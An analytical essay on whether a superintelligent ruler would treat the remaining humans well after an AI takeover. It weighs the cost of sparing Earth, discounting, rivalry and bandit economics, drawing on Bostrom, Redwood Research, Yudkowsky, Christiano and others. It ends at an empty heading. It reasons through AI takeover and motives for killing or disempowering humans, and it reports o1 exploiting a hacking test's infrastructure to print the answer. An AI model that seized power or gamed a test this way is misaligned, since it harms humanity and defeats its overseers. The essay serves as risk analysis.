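# Would a Superintelligent Ruler Treat the Remaining Humans Well?

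## What the question asks and what good treatment could mean

A superintelligence is an artificial system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Much research on AI risk is about whether such a system might take power from humanity. The question here is what would happen to everyone else if one superintelligent agent, or a small group of people who control one, already held all effective power and no longer needed human work.

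"Everybody else", or the remaining population, means whoever is still alive after the takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, leaves open whether the seizure of power would kill most people or almost nobody. Whether the survivors stay alive, whether they live tolerably, and whether they keep any say over their future are separate questions, because a ruler might keep ten million people in good health for ever without consulting them.

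### A ruler without rivals

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic would fit this definition, and so would a world dictatorship or a friendly machine that nobody could thwart. A singleton might even leave its inhabitants to their own pursuits and enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that they hardly noticed it. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

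We can't infer how a singleton treats people from the fact that it exists, but we can infer that bad treatment would be hard to correct. When a single country ruins itself today, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology eventually filters in, and reformers and rebels can copy more flourishing societies abroad. Bostrom points out that none of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton, because there would be no other societies outside it. He adds that a singleton could remain stable forever if surveillance and mind control let it stop every internal challenge before it started.

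Rivalry can protect humans, but it can also endanger them. Bostrom counts arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonise space among the problems that a singleton could solve. Redwood Research describes a case in which several AIs race to build up industry, fail to coordinate, and would each give up a substantial fraction of their resources by keeping humans alive. A ruler without rivals is free of that pressure, but it can also mistreat humans without consequences, so how it treats them depends almost entirely on what it wants.

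It matters whether the ruler is an AI pursuing its own goals or one or more humans commanding an obedient superintelligence, a system that carries out its principal's intentions instead of its own. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, finds it plausible that the human takeover would be worse, partly because he expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) takes a milder view of powerful people, describing their temperaments as modestly worse than average, which is reason to worry but not to despair. The same essay attributes past balances of power to rulers' dependence on the people they governed and to the limited information and power available to would-be oppressors. Superintelligence removes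 those limits for both kinds of ruler.

A human ruler would have human motives, very likely including some pity and possibly some grudges, so the uncertainty is about character. An AI ruler might have neither pity nor grudges. Bostrom describes a mixed case, the transcending upload, in which a person continues as a running computer emulation of their brain and then enhances themselves into a superintelligence. Such a ruler might inherit the original person's motives, but Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt them.

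### Intelligence, goals and the things every goal needs

Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent agent need not be wise or kind. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as for curing a disease. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, both as impractical theoretical constructions and as physically possible machines.

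The thesis is about what is possible, and it allows for both a superintelligence devoted to protecting humanity and one whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Bostrom suspects that the second would be easier to build. His definition of intelligence deliberately leaves open the separate dispute over whether moral insight could change a ruler's goals. If a human rules through an obedient superintelligence, the thesis applies to the superintelligence. Skill alone would not give it a conscience, so it could carry out a cruel order as ably as a generous one.

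Agents with very different final goals would want some of the same things as means to those goals. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and the shared wants that matter most to the remaining humans are resources and security. An AI that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi could always use another computer, and the Earth and its inhabitants could supply the matter and energy for it. An agent that cares only about its home planet would still have reason to harvest other star systems for material to build stronger defences around that planet. This would use few of the agent's existing resources, because one self-copying probe could start the whole process. Expansion could then continue until the accelerating growth of space had carried the remaining galaxies permanently out of reach, so the reachable universe, the part that expansion from Earth can ever get to, is finite.

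The ruler could treat people badly without hating them, because they are made of matter it could use, they live on a planet full of such matter, and some of them might cause trouble for it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue something at the expense of everything else just because it is useful for a goal. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Predicting catastrophe requires the much stronger premise that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad concludes that neither informal arguments from misaligned goals nor a leading formal theorem establishes this premise.

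Half of this objection no longer applies to a population that has already lost power, since the takeover has happened. The half that still applies is that a ruler with several goals, one of which concerns people, may stop short of taking everything even when taking it all would be useful.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is friendlier to instrumental convergence and puts it in mathematical form. He imagines an agent whose goals we do not know, and treats a position as more powerful when it lets the agent choose from a larger set of lotteries, that is, of probability distributions over outcomes. He then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such an agent will choose. A version with four outcomes shows the difficulty:

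| | Position A: strike out one outcome, then an equal chance of each of the other three | Position B: raise one outcome to a chance of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that finds three outcomes perfect (1) and one worthless (0) | expected utility 1 | expected utility 5/6 |
| Agent that finds one outcome perfect (1) and three worthless (0) | expected utility 1/3 | expected utility 1/2 |

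The agent that is easy to please prefers A and the agent that is hard to please prefers B, so we cannot say which position gives "more power" without knowing the agent's goals. This problem disappears with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because it is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and a singleton would come about as close to absolute power as anyone could. On this model, such a ruler would not advance its goals by giving up its position, although Tarsney grants that an agent might simply be averse to holding power. This makes the ruler much less likely to voluntarily return control to the remaining humans than to give them food and shelter.

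### A ladder of outcomes

Extinction is at the bottom of the scale. Redwood Research counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. The definition excludes cases where people freely choose to become uploads or choose, with full information, to die out.

At the next level, the ruler wrecks the Earth but keeps the people. Its industry might boil the oceans while a population lives on in a sealed shelter. Or the ruler might scan everyone's brain and run them as uploads, which would probably take even fewer resources.

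In a better outcome, people survive on a habitable Earth. The ruler expands into space but spares the oceans, the air and the living things that humans depend on. It gives up more this way than it would by keeping people in a shelter, because it must limit its industry on the planet where that industry begins.

The next outcome is comfort without power, in which the ruler provides for people and they lead long, healthy and pleasant lives, but they control at most a tiny share of the reachable universe. This is the mild form of permanent disempowerment, a term for any future in which humans survive but never again control more than a tiny share of the universe. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents the mild form as a likely result of building general AI soon.

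At the top, humans share in decisions about the future as a whole. Their preferences count even when the ruler disagrees, and the ruler cannot revoke the arrangement at will.

The highest level of good treatment, a share in decisions, differs in kind from those below it because it reduces the ruler's control. Providing a shelter or a protected planet takes matter and time. Tarsney observes that one agent's power need not reduce another's: in a group of friends so meek that they would all accept any pizza topping anyone suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. But where agents want different things and will not defer, one of them can secure an outcome only if the others cannot block it. A singleton can therefore make humans comfortable without giving up control, but to give them a real share in decisions it would have to admit them into the decision-making body, as in Bostrom's world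 republic.

The ladder is also not a strict scale of welfare. An upload with ample computing power might live far better than a villager on a protected Earth under a spiteful ruler, and Redwood Research allows for outcomes as bad as death or worse, for instance if an AI mistreated people to carry out a threat. Some cases fall between rungs. Redwood Research counts an upload as a death if the person would have rejected uploading on reflection. The discussion beneath *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* includes an even less generous scheme, in which the ruler lets everyone now living die and later restarts the species from genetic data and Internet archives.

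### What good treatment depends on

Four things decide where the remaining humans end up, and the lack of any one of them could be enough to undo the rest.

The ruler would need a motive to treat humans well. Redwood Research expects that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power, did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to spare them, most probably as a by-product of industrial expansion (the fast build-up of energy, machinery and computing after a takeover). The motive might be very weak. A ruler with minimal concern would care about human welfare so slightly that it would spend only a millionth or a trillionth of its resources on it.

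That motive must also be strong enough for the ruler to give up what the treatment requires. The stronger its concern for humans, the more demanding the level of treatment it would support. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* calls the balance very fragile, because slightly less concern would lead to human extinction, fast or slow, and slightly more would lead to actual power-sharing.

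Follow-through is easier to overlook. An agent can have a preference and never get round to acting on it, which would look the same as indifference from the outside. Redwood Research remarks that people and organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other business. It considers the same failure plausible but unlikely in a ruling AI.

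Finally, the concern has to persist, possibly for longer than anything in human politics has. An agent generally has reason to protect its final goals from change, because it will do more for them later if it still has them. This would preserve a ruler's kindness or its indifference. But Bostrom lists exceptions, and one may threaten minimal concern. An agent has reason to delete part of its goals if storing or processing that part takes more resources than its likely importance justifies. A preference given a trillionth of the ruler's resources might meet that condition, although it would also take very little to keep. A human ruler's concern could also be lost as moods change and heirs take over.

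Writers who expect the remaining humans to fare well give several reasons. Keeping people alive may take almost none of a ruler's resources, and people may still be useful after their labour has lost its value. An AI may have picked up a little concern for humans in training, and a human ruler may never have lost it. Superior moral reasoning may lead a superintelligence to protect weaker beings, and a human ruler may listen to advisers wiser than any before them. Other civilisations, or whoever might be running our world as a simulation, may give the ruler a reason to treat people well. All of these arguments face the difficulty that the reachable universe is finite, so the ruler's projects and the subjects' needs might one day compete for the same matter and energy.

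## How little it would cost to keep humans alive

Rough estimates show that keeping people alive would take a negligible share of a superintelligent ruler's energy and matter. Almost all of the burden would be delay, because protecting the Earth would slow the ruler's industrial expansion near its start.

### Energy and matter

A human body runs on about 100 watts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculates in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that eight billion people therefore need 800 billion watts. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts the sunlight that reaches the Earth at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the Sun's whole output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so human bodies need about four millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People also need farms, heating and hospitals. Ord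 estimates that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts today, which is fifteen times what our bodies need but only three parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output.

Leaving the Earth its natural sunlight is more generous, since most of that light falls on sea and desert. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius r = 6,400 km at a distance d = 150 million km, so it catches πr²/(4πd²) of the light, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. If the ruler needed a full year of the Sun's output to launch its first wave of space probes, doing without the Earth's share would delay the launch by about a seventieth of a second.

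A ruler that spares the Earth also gives up its 6 × 10²⁴ kg of rock and metal. Ord estimates that about 10⁵³ kg of mass and energy is within our reach, but 69% of it is dark energy, and 98% of the matter is dark matter or very thin gas that may be useless. The Earth is one part in 10²⁶ of the remaining 6 × 10⁵⁰ kg or so.

### How industrial expansion would kill people

The danger comes from how fast the ruler's industry could grow. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more of it into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. Leaving out feedbacks such as melting ice, extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, and 10% would warm it by about 7 °C. The 10% figure is roughly a thousand times humanity's present power use. If the ruler's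 industry started at today's power use and doubled every month, it would reach that point in ten months, and two months later the warming would be about 25 °C.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gives further causes of death in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An AI that was completely indifferent to life would burn the biosphere for fuel, because living things hold more energy than it takes to collect them. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about as much energy as that area receives from the Sun in ten days. If so, burning the whole biosphere would yield about ten days of the Earth's sunlight, an amount the Sun emits in less than half a millisecond. The gain is tiny, but a ruler that saw no value in living things would have no reason to leave the biosphere alone.

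Soares also expects an AI to kill people so that they cannot build a second superintelligence to challenge it. This would matter to a ruler whose power was not yet secure. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who answered Soares in the comments, thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies.

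Later the ruler might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that catches most of its light. If the swarm grew by doubling, it would go from covering 1% of the sky around the Sun to covering all of it in fewer than seven doublings, so the Earth would lose its daylight quite suddenly. Soares expects the biosphere to freeze, but that depends on where the collectors send their waste heat. A shell that radiated evenly would send the Earth roughly as much infrared as the Sun now sends it light, which might keep the planet warm, but plants couldn't grow on it. Christiano considers the wrecked climate more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere, and it would come sooner.

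### A gap for the Earth

The Earth goes round the Sun once a year, so a single hole in a shell of fixed collectors would line up with it only briefly. To keep the Earth in sunlight, it seems the ruler must leave a whole ring open along the plane of the Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point of light, a ring at Mercury's distance would need to be about 5,000 km wide and would take up about four parts in 100,000 of the shell. That is nearly 100,000 times the Earth's own share of sunlight.

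The ring would have to be much wider, though, because the Sun is not a point. For the Sun's whole disc to be visible from Earth, the opening at Mercury's distance would have to be about 850,000 km across, and the ring would take up about 0.7% of the shell. A ruler that needed a year of full solar output would be delayed by nearly three days.

But the ring is necessary only if the collectors can't move or turn. Collectors at Mercury's distance would circle the Sun every 88 days, and each could turn edge-on as it crossed the line between the Sun and the Earth. Even with a permanent ring, nearly all the light passing through it would miss the Earth, and a second band of collectors beyond the Earth's orbit could catch it. The loss would then be close to the original 4.5 parts in ten billion.

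A hole in the shell would not be enough by itself, because the Earth would then receive ordinary sunlight on top of the shell's infrared, for a total of about twice the heat it receives now. The ruler would also have to point its radiators elsewhere or screen the planet, and keep the gap clear as collectors broke down and drifted. This would probably take few resources by the standards of a civilisation that can enclose a star, but it would happen only if somebody wanted it done.

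### The price of a month

A ruler that wanted to keep the Earth habitable would have to limit the heat and pollution of its first factories, or move them into space earlier. Either way its probes would leave later, and some galaxies would have moved out of reach by then.

Light leaving the Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within this distance, fewer than 5% of those we can see. The distance shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies. A one-month delay therefore puts about one part in 60 billion (1.7 × 10⁻¹¹) out of reach, or a quarter of a galaxy.

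The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the starlight in the reachable universe, so a month's delay would lose the ruler more than a billion billion times as much as giving up that sunlight. A fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but a given delay would reduce that amount by almost the same proportion. Stars also burn while the ruler waits, but Ord estimates that they radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can turn 5.7% of its mass into light, so the wasted starlight would matter little to a ruler that could use black holes.

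These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord warns that this is not settled science, and the loss from delay could be very different if the model is wrong.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on fatalities, thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. He estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the ruler's resources, and that keeping people only as uploads would take about a trillionth, or possibly less. Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and he also thinks a month is a better guess than a year. At Ord's rate of loss, a billionth corresponds to a delay of five years and a trillionth to about 44 hours, so a month falls within Christiano's range.

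The two men agree closely, but both are guessing. Christiano concedes that the delay is hard to work out because it depends on how the expansion unfolds. He suggests that people who expect an extremely fast takeover, as MIRI does, should think of a delay of hours or days. Ord points out that the loss from a year's wait would be fully offset if the wait made the spacecraft faster, or the launch more likely to succeed, by one part in five billion. A ruler might also hold back its probes for its own purposes, in which case protecting the Earth might add no further delay.

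### When a ruler would pay

Suppose the ruler values resources linearly, so that twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much to it. Let c be the share of its resources it would lose by keeping humans alive, and let w be the weight it puts on keeping them alive, measured as the largest share it would give up to do so. If all its resources together are worth 1, then letting humans die is worth 1 to it and keeping them alive is worth 1 − c + w, so it keeps them alive whenever w is greater than c.

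| What the ruler gives up | Cost (c) | Weight of one millionth | Weight of one trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | keeps humans, with a margin of 5,000 | does not |
| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | keeps humans, with a margin of 60,000 | does not (17 times too dear) |
| Uploads only, at Greenblatt's figure | about 10⁻¹² | keeps humans, with a margin of a million | on the borderline |
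| One day's delay | 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ | keeps humans, with a margin of nearly two million | keeps humans |

A ruler with a weight of one millionth would accept a delay of 5,000 years, so the estimate of a month could be badly wrong without changing the result. A ruler with a weight of one trillionth would wait less than two days. Both would look almost perfectly indifferent from the outside, but the first would spare the Earth. The second probably would not unless it could get its industry off the planet within days, though it might still keep people as uploads.

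The rule also applies separately to each improvement in people's treatment. A ruler that cares only whether human minds continue would choose the way of continuing them that uses the fewest resources. A ruler would leave people their bodies and their planet only if the extra weight it put on them exceeded the extra share of resources they required, which is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ on these figures. So a ruler could give human survival a weight of a millionth, thousands of times the share needed for a habitable Earth, and still upload everybody because it didn't care about oceans and forests.

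None of these estimates includes giving humans a say in the future. If humans had a real vote on how to use the galaxies, they might vote for almost anything, and carrying out their choice could take any share of the ruler's resources. A weight of one millionth would not be enough for the ruler to grant them that vote.

### The billionaire and the $77

A superintelligence that gave human welfare no weight might not spare us, even if keeping us alive took only a tiny share of its resources. Yudkowsky makes this point in an essay responding to effective accelerationists, people who want AI development to go as fast as possible, who he says argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no use for the Earth. He compares the Sun's light to the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion at the time. The fraction of sunlight that reaches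 the Earth, applied to that fortune, comes to $77.18, and Arnault will not send you that much just because he is rich.

In terms of the rule, w is zero here, so it can't be greater than c, and a small c alone doesn't protect humans. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before paying for three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that to spend $77 on.

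Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument does not show a superintelligence would put no weight on humans. He writes that Arnault could spend $77 on a very expensive cookie if he wanted to, and the example depends almost entirely on that condition. An AI that did care about people would not need a large solar system to keep them alive, because 800 gigawatts would be enough. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build such care into a superintelligence, but he treats this as a separate, longer argument. Whether some small concern might appear anyway depends on how the ruler acquired its goals.

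Several readers who commented beneath *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* thought Arnault was a poor example. He has given away about $100 million, by one commenter's estimate, which is roughly 0.1% of his wealth and about two million times the fraction he is asked for in the analogy. Another reader objected that humans would be asking to keep something they already have rather than asking for a gift, and most people find that request much easier to grant.

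The best reply to these objections is that a ruler could like giving without choosing humans as the recipients. One commenter imagines a distant successor of today's chatbots telling humanity that it has had countless predecessors, and that if it set aside an Earth for humans, every earlier generation of machines would want one too. Someone else answered that humans differ from most possible beneficiaries because they already exist, so the ruler can't avoid choosing what happens to them. I find this answer fairly strong against the idea that the ruler would give at random, but it shows only that the ruler would have to consider humans, not how much it would value them.

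Another comment, which comes closest to the decision rule, distinguishes between caring a little and caring enough. An AI might be willing to pay a dollar for your survival, but if the Earth around you is being turned into a Dyson swarm, air and food become expensive artefacts that a dollar will not buy. The ruler with a weight of one trillionth is in this situation.

### Would it want every last ray?

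Everything so far assumes a ruler that wants unlimited resources. An easygoing superintelligence that wanted only a few gigawatts would have no reason to darken the Earth. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would build one, because training an AI on harder and harder problems teaches it not to give up. His example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a hacking test, the program o1 was meant to break into had failed to start. The model searched its surroundings, found an opening in the test's infrastructure, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer.

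Commenters replied that some game-playing programs stop trying to gain more once they are sure to win. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, often gave away points near the end of such games because its designers had trained it to win, regardless of the margin. So how much more a system tries to gain depends partly on whether its goal can be completed. Yudkowsky would answer that a superintelligence with a hundred different goals probably has at least one that can always use a little more energy, and that one such goal is enough to keep it seeking more.

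The linear ruler is therefore a reasonable hard case. If a ruler gained little from galaxies beyond the first billion, losing a quarter of a galaxy would matter even less to it than the table suggests, and a smaller weight would be enough. The exception is a ruler that wants the Earth specifically. Christiano mentions an AI that cares about turning this planet into a giant data centre, and no number of spare galaxies would compensate such an AI for leaving the Earth alone.

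### Impatience

A month's delay would lose the ruler little because it does not discount distant gains, even a galaxy it reaches in ten billion years. If it instead discounted the future at a steady yearly rate δ, a delay of t years would lose it roughly (δ + 2 × 10⁻¹⁰) × t of everything it hopes to gain. For any ordinary value of δ, almost all of that loss would come from the discounting rather than from galaxies that move out of reach during the delay.

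At a discount rate of 1% a year, a month's delay loses about 0.08% of the future's value, which is more than 800 times what a ruler that gives humans a weight of one millionth would accept. Such a ruler would let people die to save a month. It would not even upload them if Greenblatt's trillionth corresponds to a delay of about 44 hours, because that delay would lose about 0.005%. To accept a month's delay to spare the Earth, it would need a discount rate below about 0.0012% a year. At a rate that low, it would value something 58,000 years away at more than half of what it would be worth today.

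Redwood Research lists this kind of impatience among the cases in which an AI's small concern for humans would not save them, but adds that it makes a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from seizing power, especially if much of the value is lost by the time it wins, and it has more reason to accept a deal with humans. These incentives would not protect people after a takeover.

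Human rulers deserve more worry here than they usually get, because people who want results within their own lifetimes discount at rates far above 0.0012%. At 1% a year, a human ruler would accept a month's wait only if they valued the rest of humanity at more than one part in 1,200 of everything. Many people would easily meet that threshold, but a dictator in a hurry who saw the population as an obstacle might not.

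### Why rivals raise the price

The estimates also assume that no rival can take advantage of the time the ruler loses. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. In such a conflict, a head start of a few days hardly changes the total resources the AIs can eventually collect, but it can change which of them gets those resources.

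Suppose two AIs are equally strong and the industry of each doubles every month. If one pauses for a month to protect the Earth, its rival becomes twice as large. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their strength, the careful AI gets a third of it instead of a half, losing a third of its prospects. A singleton would lose about one part in 60 billion by the same pause. Rivalry therefore makes the loss about 20 billion times larger, and a weight of one millionth is now far too small to justify the pause. With even a two-day pause, the careful AI would lose about 2% of its share. If the stronger AI destroys the weaker one instead of dividing the universe with it, the careful AI could lose everything.

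The rivals could escape this trap by agreeing to slow down together. Their relative positions would then stay the same, and each would lose only the tiny share of cosmic resources. They would have to check on each other and punish cheating.

A singleton doesn't need such a treaty. It could stop its factories for a month and lose only a quarter of a galaxy. But this holds only once its power is secure. A ruler that still feared a rebellion, or a second superintelligence in somebody's laboratory, would lose something closer to what rivals would lose for each day it spent being careful.

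## What changes when human labour is no longer needed

For most of history, a ruler who killed or starved his subjects lost their work and their taxes. A superintelligence with enough robots would not need either. Economists have a fairly exact account of how being useful protects people from someone much stronger, so we can check what happens to that protection as people stop being useful.

### The bandit who settles down

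In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China and taxed it heavily for their own profit. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) explains that a roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect again next year, so he takes only part of the harvest and leaves people a reason to plant. He also has a reason to forbid murder, since his victims are his source of income.

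Olson calls this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest. If a ruler's taxes bring him a third of any rise in national income, he will keep paying for roads and public order as long as each extra coin he spends raises national income by at least three coins, because he gets a third of the increase back. Olson likens him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and thinks the comparison to a wolf hunting elk is misleading.

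Olson's settled bandit raises taxes until any further increase would reduce his revenue, and if he expects to fall from power soon, he confiscates whatever he can. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson's argument treats this bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and gives Stalin and Mao as cases that don't fit. An AI pursuing a fixed goal might come closer to Olson's calculating bandit than either of them did.

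### Thompson's four games

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) applies this reasoning to an AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI's goal is to make paperclips, which takes zinc that humans own. Thompson asks whether it would buy the zinc or steal it, and he weakens the humans' position a little in each of four games.

At first the humans still have a government that can punish the AI, for instance by fining it or cutting its electricity. The AI chooses whether to buy or steal, and the humans then choose whether to punish theft. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from buying, and least from punished theft. If the humans would lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, the AI expects punishment and buys. Otherwise it expects no punishment and steals.

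In the second game no human government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring territories, and people can move some of their zinc production there. If the local AI takes everything, they leave for good. A patient AI instead skims, taking little enough that they stay. People are safer here because rulers compete for what they produce. The rivals in the previous section, who would ruin the Earth to avoid falling behind, had no such reason to attract people.

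A singleton has no neighbours to flee to and nobody able to punish it, so the third game is the one that matters most here. The humans no longer have any moves. In each period the AI can trade, tax or steal, and it never trades, because taxing gets it the zinc without payment. Let S be what it gains by taking everything now, T what it gains in each period by taxing, and s what it gains in each period after a theft, when people have little reason left to produce. Let δ be its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received a period later. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

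δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the discounted future loss from stealing, and the right side is the immediate gain. Suppose stealing brings 10 once and 1 in each later period, while taxing brings 4 every period. Then the AI taxes if 9δ ≥ 6, which means δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 2/3, stealing and taxing are both worth 12.

This is an easy test to pass. If a period is a year, only a ruler who discounts the future by more than 50% a year would prefer theft. A ruler who discounts by 1% a year might be too impatient to delay its space probes by a month for humanity's sake, but it would still tax people instead of robbing them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because with backups it would have no natural lifespan. He thinks it might even commit to a fixed tax rate, or to due process before seizing property, so that people would invest more. He argues that the same logic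 would hold under enslavement, because an owner who wants the most work over time has reason to provide food, healthcare and education, and no reason to use torture that lowers output.

Nobody in this game has a say in anything, and the ruler would drop even its self-imposed rules once they stopped raising revenue.

In the fourth game, the AI has a single chance to take what it can. Humans move first and produce only enough to live on, so there is little to steal. An AI that wants more zinc must pay for it in advance. Thompson adapts the idea from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The AI pays if its discount factor for the wait is at least I/E, where E is the value of buying the zinc and I is what the AI gains by ignoring humans and doing something else. If E is 4 and I is 2, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough. A less patient AI leaves the humans alone at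 subsistence.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if punishment, escape and patience all fail. But in all four games, the AI also wants something humans make.

### When the zinc is worth nothing

Suppose human output, as the ruler values it, falls to a fraction k of its original level. The payoffs become 10k for stealing, 4k for taxing and k after a theft. The k cancels from both sides of the condition, so the threshold stays at 0.67. A patient ruler would go on taxing people even if they produced a thousandth of what they once did, provided that keeping them used none of its resources.

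But keeping people takes resources. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. A ruler of unneeded humans would have to give up land and energy, limit its industry and perhaps post guards. This upkeep is u per period. Unlike Thompson's AI, the ruler can also take everything once, get rid of the people, and have no upkeep afterwards. The table shows what each course is worth to the ruler over all time, with δ = 0.9 and u = 0.5.

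| Human output, as a share of the original | Tax every period | Take everything, leave people alive | Take everything, get rid of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 | 14 | 10 |
| 50% | 15 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 3 | −1.2 | 2 |
| 10% | −1 | −3.1 | 1 |
| 0% | −5 | −5 | 0 |

At full output the ruler taxes people, as Thompson predicts. Once output falls below one sixth of its original level, the ruler gains more by getting rid of people than by taxing them. Greater patience lowers this threshold only slightly, from 17% to 13% when δ is 0.99. The threshold can never fall below 12.5%, where the tax only just covers people's upkeep. Below 12.5%, greater patience makes getting rid of people more attractive, because a patient ruler counts more years of upkeep.

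An upkeep of 0.5 is only an illustration. The true upkeep would be a minute share of a singleton's resources, but the tax revenue would be minute too, so it matters which is larger. Any net revenue would give the ruler a reason to keep people alive, in addition to any value it placed on their survival in itself. Once upkeep exceeds revenue, the ruler would keep them alive only if it valued their survival enough to accept the loss.

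The bargain in the fourth game also fails. If the humans' zinc is worth no more to the AI than its alternatives, I/E is at least 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain the bargain. The AI then ignores the humans, who survive at subsistence in Thompson's game but outside it would have to survive next to the AI's factories.

### Comparative advantage and the horses

Thompson defends the assumption that human output would keep its value by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI might make zinc more efficiently than people do, but if its processing power were better used for interstellar engineering, it would do better to leave the zinc to people, who have fewer good alternatives.

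The principle of comparative advantage shows that some exchange would benefit both sides, but not that the weaker side would earn enough to live on. Suppose a worker whose body needs 100 watts makes one kilogram of zinc a day, and a machine running on the same 100 watts makes 50. The ruler would never give more energy for a kilogram than its machine needs to make one, so the worker would receive at most a fiftieth of the energy her body used that day. She could starve even if she traded with the ruler every day. If the ruler controlled the energy supply, it would get 50 times as much zinc by switching the 100 watts to the machine.

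Thompson's argument applies better when machines are scarce. Just after a takeover, a ruler with few robots might need people to run mines and power stations, and would then have good reason to feed them. That need would end once the ruler had built enough machines, or copies of itself, to do the work.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares responds to the comparison of humans to farm animals. Horse numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car, because horses could still pull carts but the work no longer paid for their feed. The horses that remain are alive because some people like having them around. Soares writes that cattle are safe for now, partly because people don't know how to turn the matter in a cow into something more useful than a cow, and that cultured meat might change this. By the same reasoning, an AI would stop trading with humans once it could rearrange their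 atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needs no payment.

People might still have some use that machines couldn't replace. In the discussion beneath the essay, AI researcher Carl Shulman mentions their value for science. A superintelligence might well want to study the species that built it. But it could record what it learned, and a small population or a set of scanned brains might be enough for its experiments. Scientific curiosity is therefore a weak reason to keep eight billion people, and it would be a reason to keep them happy only if the ruler wanted to study happiness.

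### What people could pay with

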